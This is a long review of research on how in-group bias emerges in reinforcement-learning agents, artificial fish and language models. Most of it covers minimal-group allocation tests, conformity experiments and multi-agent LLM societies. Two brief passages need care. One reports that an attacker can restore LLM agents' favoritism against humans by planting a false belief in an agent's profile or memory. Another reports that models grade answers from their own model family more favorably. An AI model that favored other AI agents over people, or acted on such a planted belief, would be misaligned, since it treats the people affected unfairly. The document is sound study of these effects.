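Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained agents that start with no knowledge and learn to play a simple video game. Each agent sees an area of 88 by 88 pixels around it. Its neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights), converts those pixels into an action. The first layers pick out colors and shapes. Later layers combine these with a count of what the agent has collected, and a memory unit retains earlier information. The network produces a probability for each of eight basic actions, such as moving, turning or interacting, and an estimate of the reward still to come. Each step of delay reduces the value of a future reward by 1 percent, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

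When an action brings more reward than the network estimated, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the agent more likely to take that action in situations that look similar. When it brings less, the agent becomes less likely to take it.

The agents start with random weights, so they behave randomly at first. They have no human data, no instructions and no reward for loyalty, so any preference between groups has to come from their experience in the game. But networks like theirs have a built-in tendency to respond similarly to things that look alike, which matters a great deal. In *Learning agents that acquire representations of social groups*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) had already proposed deep reinforcement learning as a way for agents to form representations of social groups without a designer specifying them.

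### Eight red agents and eight blue ones

Köster and colleagues trained eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network. Eight agents at a time play on a map scattered with red, green and blue resources, which they collect by walking over them. Two agents that have collected something can interact, and their reward is proportional to the dot product of their collections. If one agent holds 4 red and 1 green and the other holds 3 red and 2 blue, the dot product is 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 12. If the second agent held 1 green and 4 blue instead, the dot product would be 1. Agents therefore earn more reward by interacting with partners who have collected the same resources. An agent's own color has no effect on the reward.

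The agents play on two servers. One hosts games among agents of a single color, and the other mixes colors in a ratio that Köster and colleagues varied from 8:0 (no mixing) to 4:4. In the standard condition, the ratio is 6:2 and an agent plays about half its games on each server, so about 21 percent of the other players it meets are outsiders. At 4:4, the figure is only about 29 percent if the agent still plays half its games on each server. Insiders are therefore always the more familiar group.

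To measure bias, Köster and colleagues regularly copied an agent, switched off the copy's learning and placed it in a small room with two immobile partners, one red and one blue. They recorded which partner the copy chose to interact with. An unbiased agent would choose each color half the time.

Both groups developed a preference for their own color. The preference was strongest when the two groups never met, and it was weaker the more they mixed. It also faded with further training in every condition that allowed some contact. During the training games, agents interacted with their own color more often than they would have by chance, even when only two of the eight players had that color.

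The comparison between mixing ratios appears to use one trained population per ratio, with twelve agents tested from each. Agents trained together aren't independent, so the paper's very small p-values make the results look more certain than they are. But Köster and colleagues repeated the 6:2 condition four more times and also tried it with other types of vision network.

A more serious concern is that color might have come to predict behavior during training, as the shapes did in Efferson, Lalive and Fehr's experiment. This could have happened if red agents had settled on collecting green resources and blue agents on collecting red ones. Köster and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with only one kind of resource in each game, so that neither group could develop its own convention. They attribute the bias to familiarity rather than better coordination. By contrast, agents in *Perceptual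 interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* use color to guess a partner's quality because the two are correlated.

### Why familiar partners seem better

A simpler learning rule shows how unequal experience can produce a bias when both groups are equally rewarding. Suppose an agent keeps one estimate of the reward from red partners and another for blue partners. After each interaction it updates the estimate for that color:

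new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Both estimates start at 0, and every interaction gives a reward of 1, whatever the partner's color. After n interactions with a color, the estimate for that color is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table shows both estimates for a red agent that has four interactions with red partners for every one with a blue partner.

| Total interactions | With red | With blue | Estimate for red | Estimate for blue | Difference |
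|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The agent starts out neutral, becomes biased and then loses the bias, although it never has a bad experience with a blue partner and the ratio of contacts never changes. The bias appears because the agent's estimate for red partners approaches the true value sooner than its estimate for blue partners. If it has no contact with blue partners, its estimate for them stays at 0 and the bias is permanent.

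The direction of the bias depends on the agent's initial estimates. If the agent began by expecting a reward of 2, its estimate for red would fall toward 1 faster, and after 20 interactions it would prefer blue partners, with estimates of 1.66 for blue and 1.19 for red. Familiarity produces in-group bias in this example only when interactions turn out better than the agent first expected. By the same reasoning, agents whose encounters were mostly harmful would probably learn to avoid their own group first, though Köster and colleagues didn't test this.

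In a real neural network, what an agent learns about red partners also affects how it responds to blue ones, and more so if the two groups look alike. Suppose each interaction with one color also moves the estimate for the other, but only half as strongly. After the same 20 interactions, the estimates would be 0.85 for red and 0.71 for blue, a difference of 0.14, compared with 0.47 when the estimates are separate.

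Köster and colleagues made the groups look more alike by replacing pure red and pure blue with pairs of purples, in two steps that reduced the color difference to two thirds and then one third of its original size. The bias shrank as the colors became more similar.

They also changed the map to separate seeing outsiders from interacting with them. In one version, a wall kept the two colors apart but let them see each other, and the bias was very high. People, by contrast, tend to like things better after seeing them more often, which is called the mere exposure effect. The agents needed rewarding interactions with outsiders, as the learning rule above would predict, because seeing a partner changes no estimate. In another version, seven of the map's eight cells held one red and one blue starting place, so the only available partner was often an outsider. The bias disappeared, except in the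 8:0 condition, where the groups still never met.

### When the bias fades and when it persists

The bias faded in these experiments partly because agents couldn't avoid outsiders forever. They kept reappearing at new places on a shared map, and interacting with either color was equally rewarding. Köster and colleagues point out that people who can choose whom they interact with may never get the experience that would correct their bias.

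An unbiased agent can also end up interacting mostly with its own color because of how other agents behave. Köster and colleagues trained one population entirely in games with four red and four blue agents, without a separate server for each color. They then placed some of these agents in a game with agents from the biased 6:2 population. The newcomers interacted more with their own color than before, because the biased agents sought out partners of their own color and an interaction needs only one agent to start it. The newcomers' learning was switched off, so their strategies hadn't changed, but an observer might easily conclude that they had picked up the habit by imitation.

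In people, experience may change behavior without changing opinions. *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias* reports that such learning made participants less biased in whom they approached but did not change their more favorable impressions of in-group members. The test with two partners measures only the choice of whom to approach.

### Telling outsiders apart

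In another experiment, Köster and colleagues gave each agent one distinctive pixel so that others could recognize it. They also made one agent of each color a worse partner. Interacting with it froze both agents for longer than the usual 16 time steps, which left them less time to earn rewards. The mixed server had seven agents of one color and one of the other.

Agents learned to avoid the bad partner in both groups when the delay was long, and in neither when it was short. At intermediate delays, they were better at avoiding the bad partner in their own group than the one in the other group. When the distinctive pixel was darker, agents needed a longer delay to learn to avoid the bad partner.

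Populations with a larger gap in this ability also had a larger overall bias, with a correlation of 0.63 for the brighter pixel and 0.58 for the darker one. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents blame the whole outside group for the one bad partner they can't identify. The correlations don't establish this, since each comes from only 13 populations, and a population that happened to have less contact with outsiders would score higher on both measures even without such blame.

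Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, tested the causal claim more directly. In their simulation, the only difference between insiders and outsiders is that agents can't tell outsiders apart. A thousand agents belong to two random groups, and each repeatedly plays the donation game with the same ten neighbors, with b = 3 and c = 1. From its own games, an agent estimates the probability p that a partner helps when the agent helps, and the probability q that the partner helps when the agent refuses. It helps if

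pb − c > qb

This is the same inequality that decides whether helpers do better than free riders, but here p and q are one agent's estimates about its partners. Each estimate equals (times the partner helped + 1) / (number of games + 2), where p counts only games in which the agent helped and q only games in which it refused. Both start at 1/2, so at first helping looks worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and refusing looks worth 1.5, and everyone refuses. After five mutual refusals, q has fallen to 1/7 and refusing looks worth only 0.43, less than the 0.5 for helping, so the agent tries helping.

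The agent goes through this process separately for each insider but keeps one shared pair of estimates for all outsiders. About five of its ten neighbors are outsiders, so five refusals can accumulate in roughly one round, and cooperation between groups initially rises faster than within them. But if the first outsider it helps refuses, p falls to 1/3 and helping looks worth nothing. The agent then refuses all the outsiders it knows, including those that would have helped. The outsiders it refuses then lower their estimates for its whole group.

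When agents could tell everyone apart, they helped insiders and outsiders equally, about 84 percent of the time. When they couldn't tell outsiders apart, cooperation collapsed between groups but survived within them. The program occasionally replaces agents with newcomers that have learned nothing and refuse everyone at first, which can repeatedly trigger such a breakdown. Raising the benefit of helping reduced the favoritism. So did dividing the population into more groups, because each agent then had fewer neighbors from any one outside group.

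This result meets the definition of in-group favoritism more fully than the choice between a red and a blue partner, because agents treat insiders better when they meet them. No agent copies another, and success doesn't affect which agents remain in the population. However, Montrey and Shultz built the difference in perception into their agents. Köster and colleagues' experiment shows how such a difference could arise from unequal contact, but their agents never had to decide whether to give up some of their own reward to help another agent.

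### Curious fish

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, found that agents given no external reward preferred their groupmates. Their artificial fish see through a camera on the head and learn to swim in a virtual tank. Their only reward comes from curiosity. In one version, a second network predicts what the fish will see after its next movement, and the reward increases with the prediction error. The fish therefore learns to seek out things it can't yet predict.

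McGraw and colleagues raised four orange simulated fish together in one small tank and four blue ones in another. They then switched off learning and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most fish spent almost all their time near the color they had grown up with, whichever of the four curiosity algorithms the researchers used. When all eight fish shared a tank, they separated by color.

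In an earlier version of the study, *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023), five of the eight artificial fish spent more than 90 percent of their time near the familiar color, while the other three spent 55 to 63 percent. The two shoals stayed in place and swam in the same way, differing only in color. The real zebrafish on which McGraw and colleagues modeled the experiment spent about 62 percent of their time with the familiar kind. Most of the artificial fish showed a stronger preference, perhaps because they never get hungry or cold and so have nothing else to do.

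McGraw and colleagues explain that a reward for novelty can produce a preference for a familiar color because, in an otherwise plain white tank, the other fish are the least predictable things to look at. A fish that grows up among orange fish learns to keep orange shapes in view, and it continues to follow them once learning stops. The researchers expect that a fish that kept learning would turn to the unfamiliar color and probably wouldn't develop the preference, though they didn't test this. Köster and colleagues' agents lost their bias with further learning because they gradually discovered that outsiders were equally rewarding. A developer who trains agents in separate groups and then fixes their weights could therefore preserve a bias that more training with outsiders would have removed.

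Two control conditions support this account. Fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference for either color. When McGraw and colleagues cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its normal strength, the fish generally didn't develop social preferences. In this setting, fish seem to need both experience of other fish and a strong enough curiosity reward to develop these preferences, although other learning algorithms might produce the same behavior.

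The artificial fish and the red and blue agents all grew up with their own color, so their behavior doesn't show whether an agent prefers partners like itself or partners it knows. According to the review *Social Preference Tests in Zebrafish*, real zebrafish that grew up with a different strain in experiments, striped fish with stripeless or stripeless with striped, preferred that strain to their own. If the artificial agents work the same way, their apparent loyalty to their own group is a preference for early companions, and agents that grew up among outsiders would prefer outsiders.

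### When the agent chooses whom to learn about

In both experiments, the agents' preferences followed from a separation that the researchers imposed, so the experiments don't explain how such separation could begin. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) simulates an agent whose own choices give it unequal experience of different groups. The agent can ask a member of any of four groups for help, and members of every group help with probability 0.9. It starts out expecting each group to help half the time. If the first group it tries helps, the agent's expectation for that group rises to 2/3, then to 3/4 after a second success, while its expectations for the other three stay at 1/2. The agent usually chooses groups with higher expectations, so it keeps returning to the first group and rarely learns that the others are just as good.

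Over 40 rounds, agents that learned from reward alone interacted mostly with one group and rated it above the rest. Agents that chose groups at random interacted equally with all four and estimated their helpfulness more accurately. Since the true rewards were the same in both conditions, the reward learners' error came from sampling the groups unequally.

Language models behave similarly when they receive feedback on their choices. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models fill 40 job vacancies with candidates from four fictional groups. Every candidate had a 90 percent chance of success in every job, and the model learned after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. The models increasingly reserved particular kinds of job for particular groups. The study measured this on a scale from 0, where each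 group's members are spread evenly over four kinds of job, to 2, where each group gets only one kind. Random assignment scored 0.25, human participants scored 0.84, and the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39.

The pairings of groups and jobs varied a good deal from run to run, which suggests that most of them came from early successes within each run rather than from associations with the groups' names in the training data. Models generally stratified less when only one candidate in ten succeeded, as we would expect if early success discourages further exploration. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors.

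Neither experiment produces in-group favoritism, because the agent making the choices belongs to none of the groups. Chance largely determines which group it favors. An agent would come to favor its own group only if something made early contact with that group's members more likely, as the separate servers and tanks did.

### What imitation could still add

Köster and colleagues' agents never copied another agent's network or saw its rewards. They could have learned something like imitation, since collecting the same resources as others raises the reward, but this advantage disappears when there is only one resource to collect. The artificial fish follow one another, but each learned to do so from its own curiosity reward. A preference for one's own group therefore doesn't require imitation, and Montrey and Shultz's simulation shows that unequal treatment doesn't require it either.

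None of these studies tests whether imitation is sufficient to produce bias, because none adds it to agents that have no bias. Imitation might speed up the decline of an existing bias if agents with little contact with outsiders copied agents that had learned to value them. It might delay that decline if agents copied only equally inexperienced insiders.

Reward learning can also replace imitation when agents need to coordinate. In *The emergence of segregation*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020) replaced imitation with reinforcement learning in coordination games between agents with fixed markers, and concluded that it could explain many cases of ethnic markers. If agents both copy others and learn from their own rewards, turning off copying tests its effect fairly only if each agent's contact with insiders and outsiders stays the same.

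## What a group label does to a language model

Unlike Köster and colleagues' agents, a language model has learned from human writing about group loyalty, and probably about Tajfel's experiments, before anyone assigns it to a group. Any favoritism it then shows may come from that writing.

The label effect is the favoritism that a group label produces in an agent that hasn't yet encountered any other agents. This favoritism can't come from copying others, but it determines how much favoritism a population of such agents starts with.

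### Completing "We are" and "They are"

The best evidence that models learn group bias from text comes from a test that assigns them no group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Each model wrote 2,000 sentences, and a separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then estimated how much the opening words changed the odds of each classification, adjusting for sentence length and repeated words. An earlier version with the same title (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) covers 56 models.

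In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are". If 30 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 percent of the "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are". All but four of the 56 models produced positive sentences more often after "We are", and all but six produced negative sentences more often after "They are".

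People write much the same way. In four collections of web text that developers use for training, the corresponding figures were 68 and 69 percent. Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from this human average. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports that chatbot users were also biased in real conversations, with figures of 86 percent for positive "we" sentences and 158 percent for negative "they" sentences.

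The bias was weaker in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, than in base models, which have only learned to continue text. Part of this difference may come from the prompts. Many chat models wouldn't continue "We are" on its own, so Hu and colleagues gave them a longer prompt with a sentence from the web as context. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, the longer one reduced the bias in some and increased it in another. Compared with base models of the same size, instruction-tuned models wrote less hostile sentences about "they", but their sentences about "we" were not significantly less positive.

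Hu and colleagues also trained three families of small models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. The figure for positive "we" sentences rose from 86 to 361 percent, and the one for negative "they" sentences from 82 to 550 percent. With one small model, they repeated the training after removing every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the posts. Both biases ended near or below their original levels. This is good evidence that models can acquire the bias from text. In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025) also considers the training data its likely source.

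These completions don't amount to in-group favoritism, because the model has no group and nothing to share out. One model in the study wrote "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds like text from a company website. The test measures how people write about "us" and "them" and how faithfully a model reproduces that writing.

### Groups with arbitrary names

Tajfel's test is easy to give to a language model. The experimenter writes a group name into the prompt, identifies two other agents by their group names, and asks the model to divide some points between them. According to Chen, Lee's *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026) sorted agents into arbitrary groups, had each make a single allocation, and found that they favored their own group. The agents never interacted with the recipients and lost nothing by giving points away.

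Chen ran a test of this kind on 18 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, with the labels either visible or hidden. Showing the labels widened the gap in favor of the agent's own group by 1.6 to 9.6 points on 15 of the models. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly. Small changes in wording also changed the effect, and calling the groups "teams" raised it to its maximum of 10 points on two models. The effect shrank sharply on most models when the agent could keep points for itself.

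In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents choices closer to Tajfel's. They divided 64 agents into two groups and gave each agent a table with 13 ways to allocate points between two recipients. Each step along the table gave one recipient more points and the other fewer, so an unbiased agent would tend to choose from the middle. The table had three versions, in which an outsider lost two points, one point or half a point for every point an insider gained.

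When the recipients came from different groups, the agents' choices shifted toward the insider in all three versions. The version with the double penalty is the most informative because favoring the insider there reduces the total, so an agent maximizing total points would have favored the outsider.

Labels also affect whom a model believes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to science and logic problems. Before answering, each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of the time the models abandoned their own judgment and adopted that wrong answer. Without group labels, they did so 13.3 percent of the time.

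| Groups | All seven from the model's own group | All seven from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |

With the color labels, the models became slightly more likely to follow insiders, but the larger effect was that they became less likely to follow outsiders. Swapping the two colors hardly changed the results, so the particular color mattered little. People reacted more strongly to labels in the 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted. Participants followed an obviously wrong majority 32 percent of the time without labels, 58 percent when the majority belonged to their own group and 8 percent when it belonged to the other group.

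Because the majority was always wrong, distrusting outsiders made the models more accurate here, but it would make them less accurate whenever the outsiders were right. Soffer and colleagues also tested adding one participant who gave the correct answer. This made no difference when that participant belonged to the same group as the majority. When the participant was an outsider and the majority were insiders, the models followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4 percent of the time on average across the three kinds of group, compared with 16.7 percent without the outsider. This is possibly because group and answer now matched exactly, so the prompt looked like a dispute between two sides.

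Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the group effects and halved the rate when there were no labels, to 6.7 percent. With color labels, the rate was still slightly higher for insiders (8.0 percent) than for outsiders (4.8 percent). Reasoning may help mainly because these questions have correct answers. Chen's allocation task has none, and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, still showed label effects of 4.5 and 8.2 points on it.

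### Similar personas and shared model families

Developers often give an agent a persona, a short description of a person to play. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used similar personas in place of group names. They started from descriptions of fictional Americans of different ages, occupations and interests, and had a model write variants at six levels of similarity, from 0 to 1. They counted variants at 0.6 or above as insiders and the rest as outsiders.

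An agent first answered a question alone. It then saw answers from one insider and one outsider, in random order, and answered again. Lei and colleagues counted only cases in which the first answer was correct, and in the main test both peers gave wrong answers, each a different one. Their measure of bias was

bias = P(adopts the insider's wrong answer) − P(adopts the outsider's wrong answer)

Lei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on seven sets of questions. All three models adopted the insider's wrong answers substantially more often than the outsider's, and the bias grew steadily as the gap in similarity widened. When only one peer spoke, the models also accepted the same wrong answer more often from an insider than from an outsider. Removing the persona descriptions brought the bias close to zero, so the models were responding to the descriptions and not to the answers.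 When one peer was right, accuracy improved much more if that peer was an insider. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from outsiders.

But unlike an arbitrary tag, a persona can give an agent a reason to trust a peer. If an agent plays a nurse, another nurse may well know more about what it needs to know. At a similarity of 1, the peer's persona is close to the agent's own, so trusting the peer is almost like trusting itself. Playing a person convincingly might also include trusting similar people, as people do. The experiment therefore shows that personas can distort how agents share information, but it doesn't show favoritism without a reason.

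A model's family isn't arbitrary either, since models from the same developer often share training data and methods. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, 10 of the 12 models followed a wrong majority from their own family more often than an unlabeled one. The average increase wasn't statistically significant because of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which followed the unlabeled majority 40.8 percent of the time and conformed less under every label. Without it, the average increase was 4.4 percentage points and clearly significant. The lower trust in outsiders is harder to interpret because the other family was always GPT, and the models may have learned to trust GPT in particular less.

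Models can also favor their own family without seeing a label. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude models tended to give higher grades to answers from other models in their own families, even after the researchers adjusted for answer quality. Llama and Mistral models did not. A preference for a familiar style could explain this favoritism. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates style from labels by giving some agents the wrong family name and others a neutral one while they exchange messages in team games. If an agent responds to a false label as it would to a true one, it can't be relying on style.

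### When the others are human

AI models seem to treat people better than other outsiders, even though people are the most obvious outsiders to them. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, human participants were the only outsiders whose wrong answers the models didn't significantly discount. The models did follow a majority of AI assistants more often, which could be a problem where people and AI agents make decisions together. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may keep them from discounting human opinions. They also offer the simpler explanation that the models assumed unlabeled participants were human, so adding the label "human" changed little.

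Wang and colleagues found a similar exception in their allocation test. When they told agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favoritism disappeared. With one recipient from each group, the agents again chose from the middle of the table, much as they did when both recipients came from the same group.

However, when the agents weren't sure that the others were really human, they favored other AI agents again. Wang and colleagues also showed that an attacker could restore the bias by planting the false belief that an agent wasn't dealing with people in its profile or memory. They conclude that the model has absorbed a general group bias from human text, and that a separate norm of fairness toward people suppresses this bias only when the model recognizes a person. The results fit this account, but we can't tell from choices alone whether a model contains two separate mechanisms.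 An agent might instead choose more carefully because it thinks the points will go to someone real.

The exception offers little reassurance about a population of AI agents, because a norm about people doesn't cover agents that interact only with one another. Wang and colleagues' agents were biased in that setting.

### Could the model be reciting the literature?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) respond to an experiment in which pairs of language models repeatedly chose a word, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Whole populations came to agree on one word without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg argue that such experiments can't distinguish new behavior from recalled behavior, because research on these games is probably in the training data and the models may have known how the game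 should go.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and knew that they should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would settle on one word. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words with unusual symbols would help, because models could still recognize the game's structure.

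In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that recognizing the game doesn't explain their results, because knowing that players should agree doesn't tell a model which of two equally good words to choose. When they questioned the models, every model assumed it had a single partner rather than a whole population. In the original experiment, small groups of agents could also overturn an established word by sticking to another, which wouldn't happen if the models were following a script.

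This is a good defense of the word game but not of the minimal group experiment. A model trained on the literature about Tajfel's experiments can reproduce the choice participants are expected to make. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with interchangeable options partly to avoid this problem. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People's behavior in that game is well documented, and in informal tests most models gave the literature as the basis for their choices. A one-shot allocation between Blue and Green has the same weakness.

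*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that recognizing an experiment can greatly change how a model behaves in it. Bose ran classic experiments with and without naming them in the prompt, using either the textbook material or invented substitutes. In a test where other participants unanimously misjudge the length of a line, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed them 83 percent of the time with the textbook lines and 39 percent with invented symbols. Two Llama models almost never followed the majority, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. For gpt-oss-120B, the name produced the entire effect, either by reminding the model of the expected result or by acting as an instruction to produce it.

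Bose's minimal group test gave less clear results. Bose measured favoritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, divided by the total, so a 60–40 split scores 0.2. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.22 to 0.25 with Tajfel's painters and 0.13 to 0.15 with nonsense groups assigned by coin flip. People score about 0.35. The model's scores exclude a low-agreeableness persona, which reduced favoritism further. The higher scores with Tajfel's painters suggest that familiar material strengthens the bias.

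But the model often refused to divide the points. Without a persona, naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14 to 24 percent for the painters and lowered it from 19 to 10 percent for the nonsense groups. The scores for the two kinds of group therefore leave out different shares of the answers. Bose's program at first counted the refusals as unreadable output because it didn't recognize their curly apostrophes.

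### What a convincing test would need

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six criteria for simulations with language models, whose initials form the name.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another's actions, not to summaries that the researcher supplies |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned |
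| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the expected result |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data about people, not on another model |

In an audit of 576 studies from 350 papers, 91.1 percent clearly failed at least one criterion, and only 14 studies met all six criteria. Six leading models could work out a study's purpose from its instructions in 65.2 percent of cases. The figure was 50.8 percent in an earlier pilot with older models, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the increase may partly reflect a different set of studies. When the researchers repeated five well-known simulations under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed.

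For claims about AI agents, interaction, memory and unawareness of the test's purpose matter much more than realism. Realism is essential for claims about human society, but a claim about AI agents can be true whether or not they resemble people. A population of identical agents is a weak model of a town, but a developer might well deploy many copies of one model. One-shot label tests have no real interaction or memory, and their prompts often reveal the purpose. Soffer and colleagues' prompts, for instance, told some models that they were taking part in "a group study".

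A model can recognize an experiment without acting on that knowledge, however. Asking it what a setup resembles also prompts it to look for a match it might otherwise have ignored. A better check is to vary how recognizable the experiment is and see whether behavior changes, as Bose did. Researchers should also count refusals as results, swap the labels, and run the same test with the labels hidden. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) compared visible and hidden labels over 500 turns and found bias only when the labels were visible.

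Barrie and Törnberg see strict control of the training data and a completely new game as firmer solutions. They point out that a new game would have to model some interesting human behavior, and that researchers would then need to show that language models behave as people do. Studying the agents themselves doesn't require showing that they behave like people, so a new game is more practical for that purpose than Barrie and Törnberg suggest.

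Another solution is to design the experiment so that the textbook result conflicts with what the agent has seen. A model that is reciting Tajfel should favor its own group whatever it has seen the others do. Chen tried this, and the agents favored the other group after seeing their own group do so.

An experiment on imitation needs agents that start out neutral, so the three models that split the points evenly in Chen's test are good candidates. Starting with neutral agents wouldn't guarantee an unbiased population, however. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify individual biases, reverse them or create new ones, and that the outcome depends on the number of agents.

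## Language-model agents copying the favoritism they observe

Chen tested whether language-model agents pick up favoritism from one another by letting them interact in small societies and measuring how much this experience added to the label effect.

### Separating the label from the history

Each society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. The agents know one another only by codes such as A7. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The program then adds the result to the records of the agents involved, for example, that A7 of the Blue group gave 4 points to a Gold agent and 6 to another Blue. After ten rounds, an agent's record contains about thirty such entries.

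Each agent then makes a series of single choices, with no memory of one when it makes the next. Chen varied one thing at a time, such as whether the agent could see its record or the candidates' group labels. Favoritism is the number of points an agent gives the insider minus the number it gives the outsider. The two effects are differences between conditions:

label effect = favoritism with labels but no history − favoritism with neither

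history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels but no history

In the experiment's costless version, agents must give away all ten points. In the costly version, they may keep some, so giving points leaves them with fewer. The table shows both effects for GPT-4.1-mini.

| | Label effect | History effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must give away all points | 6.23 | 0.42 | 6.65 |
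| Agents can keep points | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.61 |

The combined effect of labels and history, measured as the difference between an agent with both and an agent with neither, is similar whether giving is costless or costly. Nearly all of it comes from the label when giving is costless, but about two thirds comes from history when giving is costly.

Chen attributes the small history effect in the costless version to a ceiling, since agents already give insiders most of the points based on the label alone. This explanation fits GPT-5.6 Terra, whose label effect was 9.57 out of a possible 10, better than it fits GPT-4.1-mini. If GPT-4.1-mini showed no favoritism without labels, it gave insiders about 8.1 points and outsiders about 1.9 with labels, so history could still have widened the gap by up to 3.8 points.

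The same pattern appeared on most of the other models. On all twelve OpenAI models with a label effect above 3 points when agents could not keep points, the effect fell by about 2 to 7 points when they could. When agents could keep points, the history effect was about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

### Giving more or dividing less evenly

These effects are measured in points, so they depend on how much an agent gives as well as how it divides what it gives. When Chen changed the costless prompt to let agents keep points, they kept about four and the label effect fell to about 2.6. A gap of 2.6 in the remaining six points means about 4.3 for the insider and 1.7 for the outsider. The insider therefore gets about 72 percent of what is given, compared with 81 percent for GPT-4.1-mini in the costless version. Much of the drop in the label effect seems to come from agents giving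 less, so the label may influence costly decisions more than the raw figures suggest.

The same problem affects the history effect in the opposite direction. Agents on most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history, but at most 2.8 with one. Suppose an agent first keeps 6 points and gives an insider 3 and an outsider 1. After ten rounds, it keeps nothing and gives them 7.5 and 2.5. The gap has grown from 2 points to 5, although the insider still gets three quarters of the points given away. Some of the history effect may therefore be a general increase in generosity.

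Generosity can't explain the whole effect, because its size depends on what the history contains, as the scripted histories below show. The effect also grows with the amount of history. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra showed nearly the full effect after two rounds, while in GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 it was still growing after ten.

The history effect depends heavily on prompt wording in weaker models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10, so the result in the table above disappears when the style changes. On GPT-4o, the effect fell from 2.45 to 0.58. On nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those nine.

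Each combination of model and condition also has only four to eight societies, although the whole study includes about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million model calls. Agents in one society share a history, so they don't count as independent observations. Eight societies are enough to establish an effect as large and consistent as GPT-5.6 Terra's 7.75 points (95 percent confidence interval, 7.41 to 8.09), but they are much less useful for ranking similar models or ruling out small effects.

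### Strangers with a familiar label

Agents that only repaid individuals who had helped them would have no reason to favor one stranger over another. Chen introduced two new agents, one with each group's label, and told the others that neither had interacted with anyone yet. On GPT-4.1-mini, history increased favoritism between these strangers by 3.49 points in the costly version, almost as much as between familiar agents. The effect of history carried over to strangers on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models.

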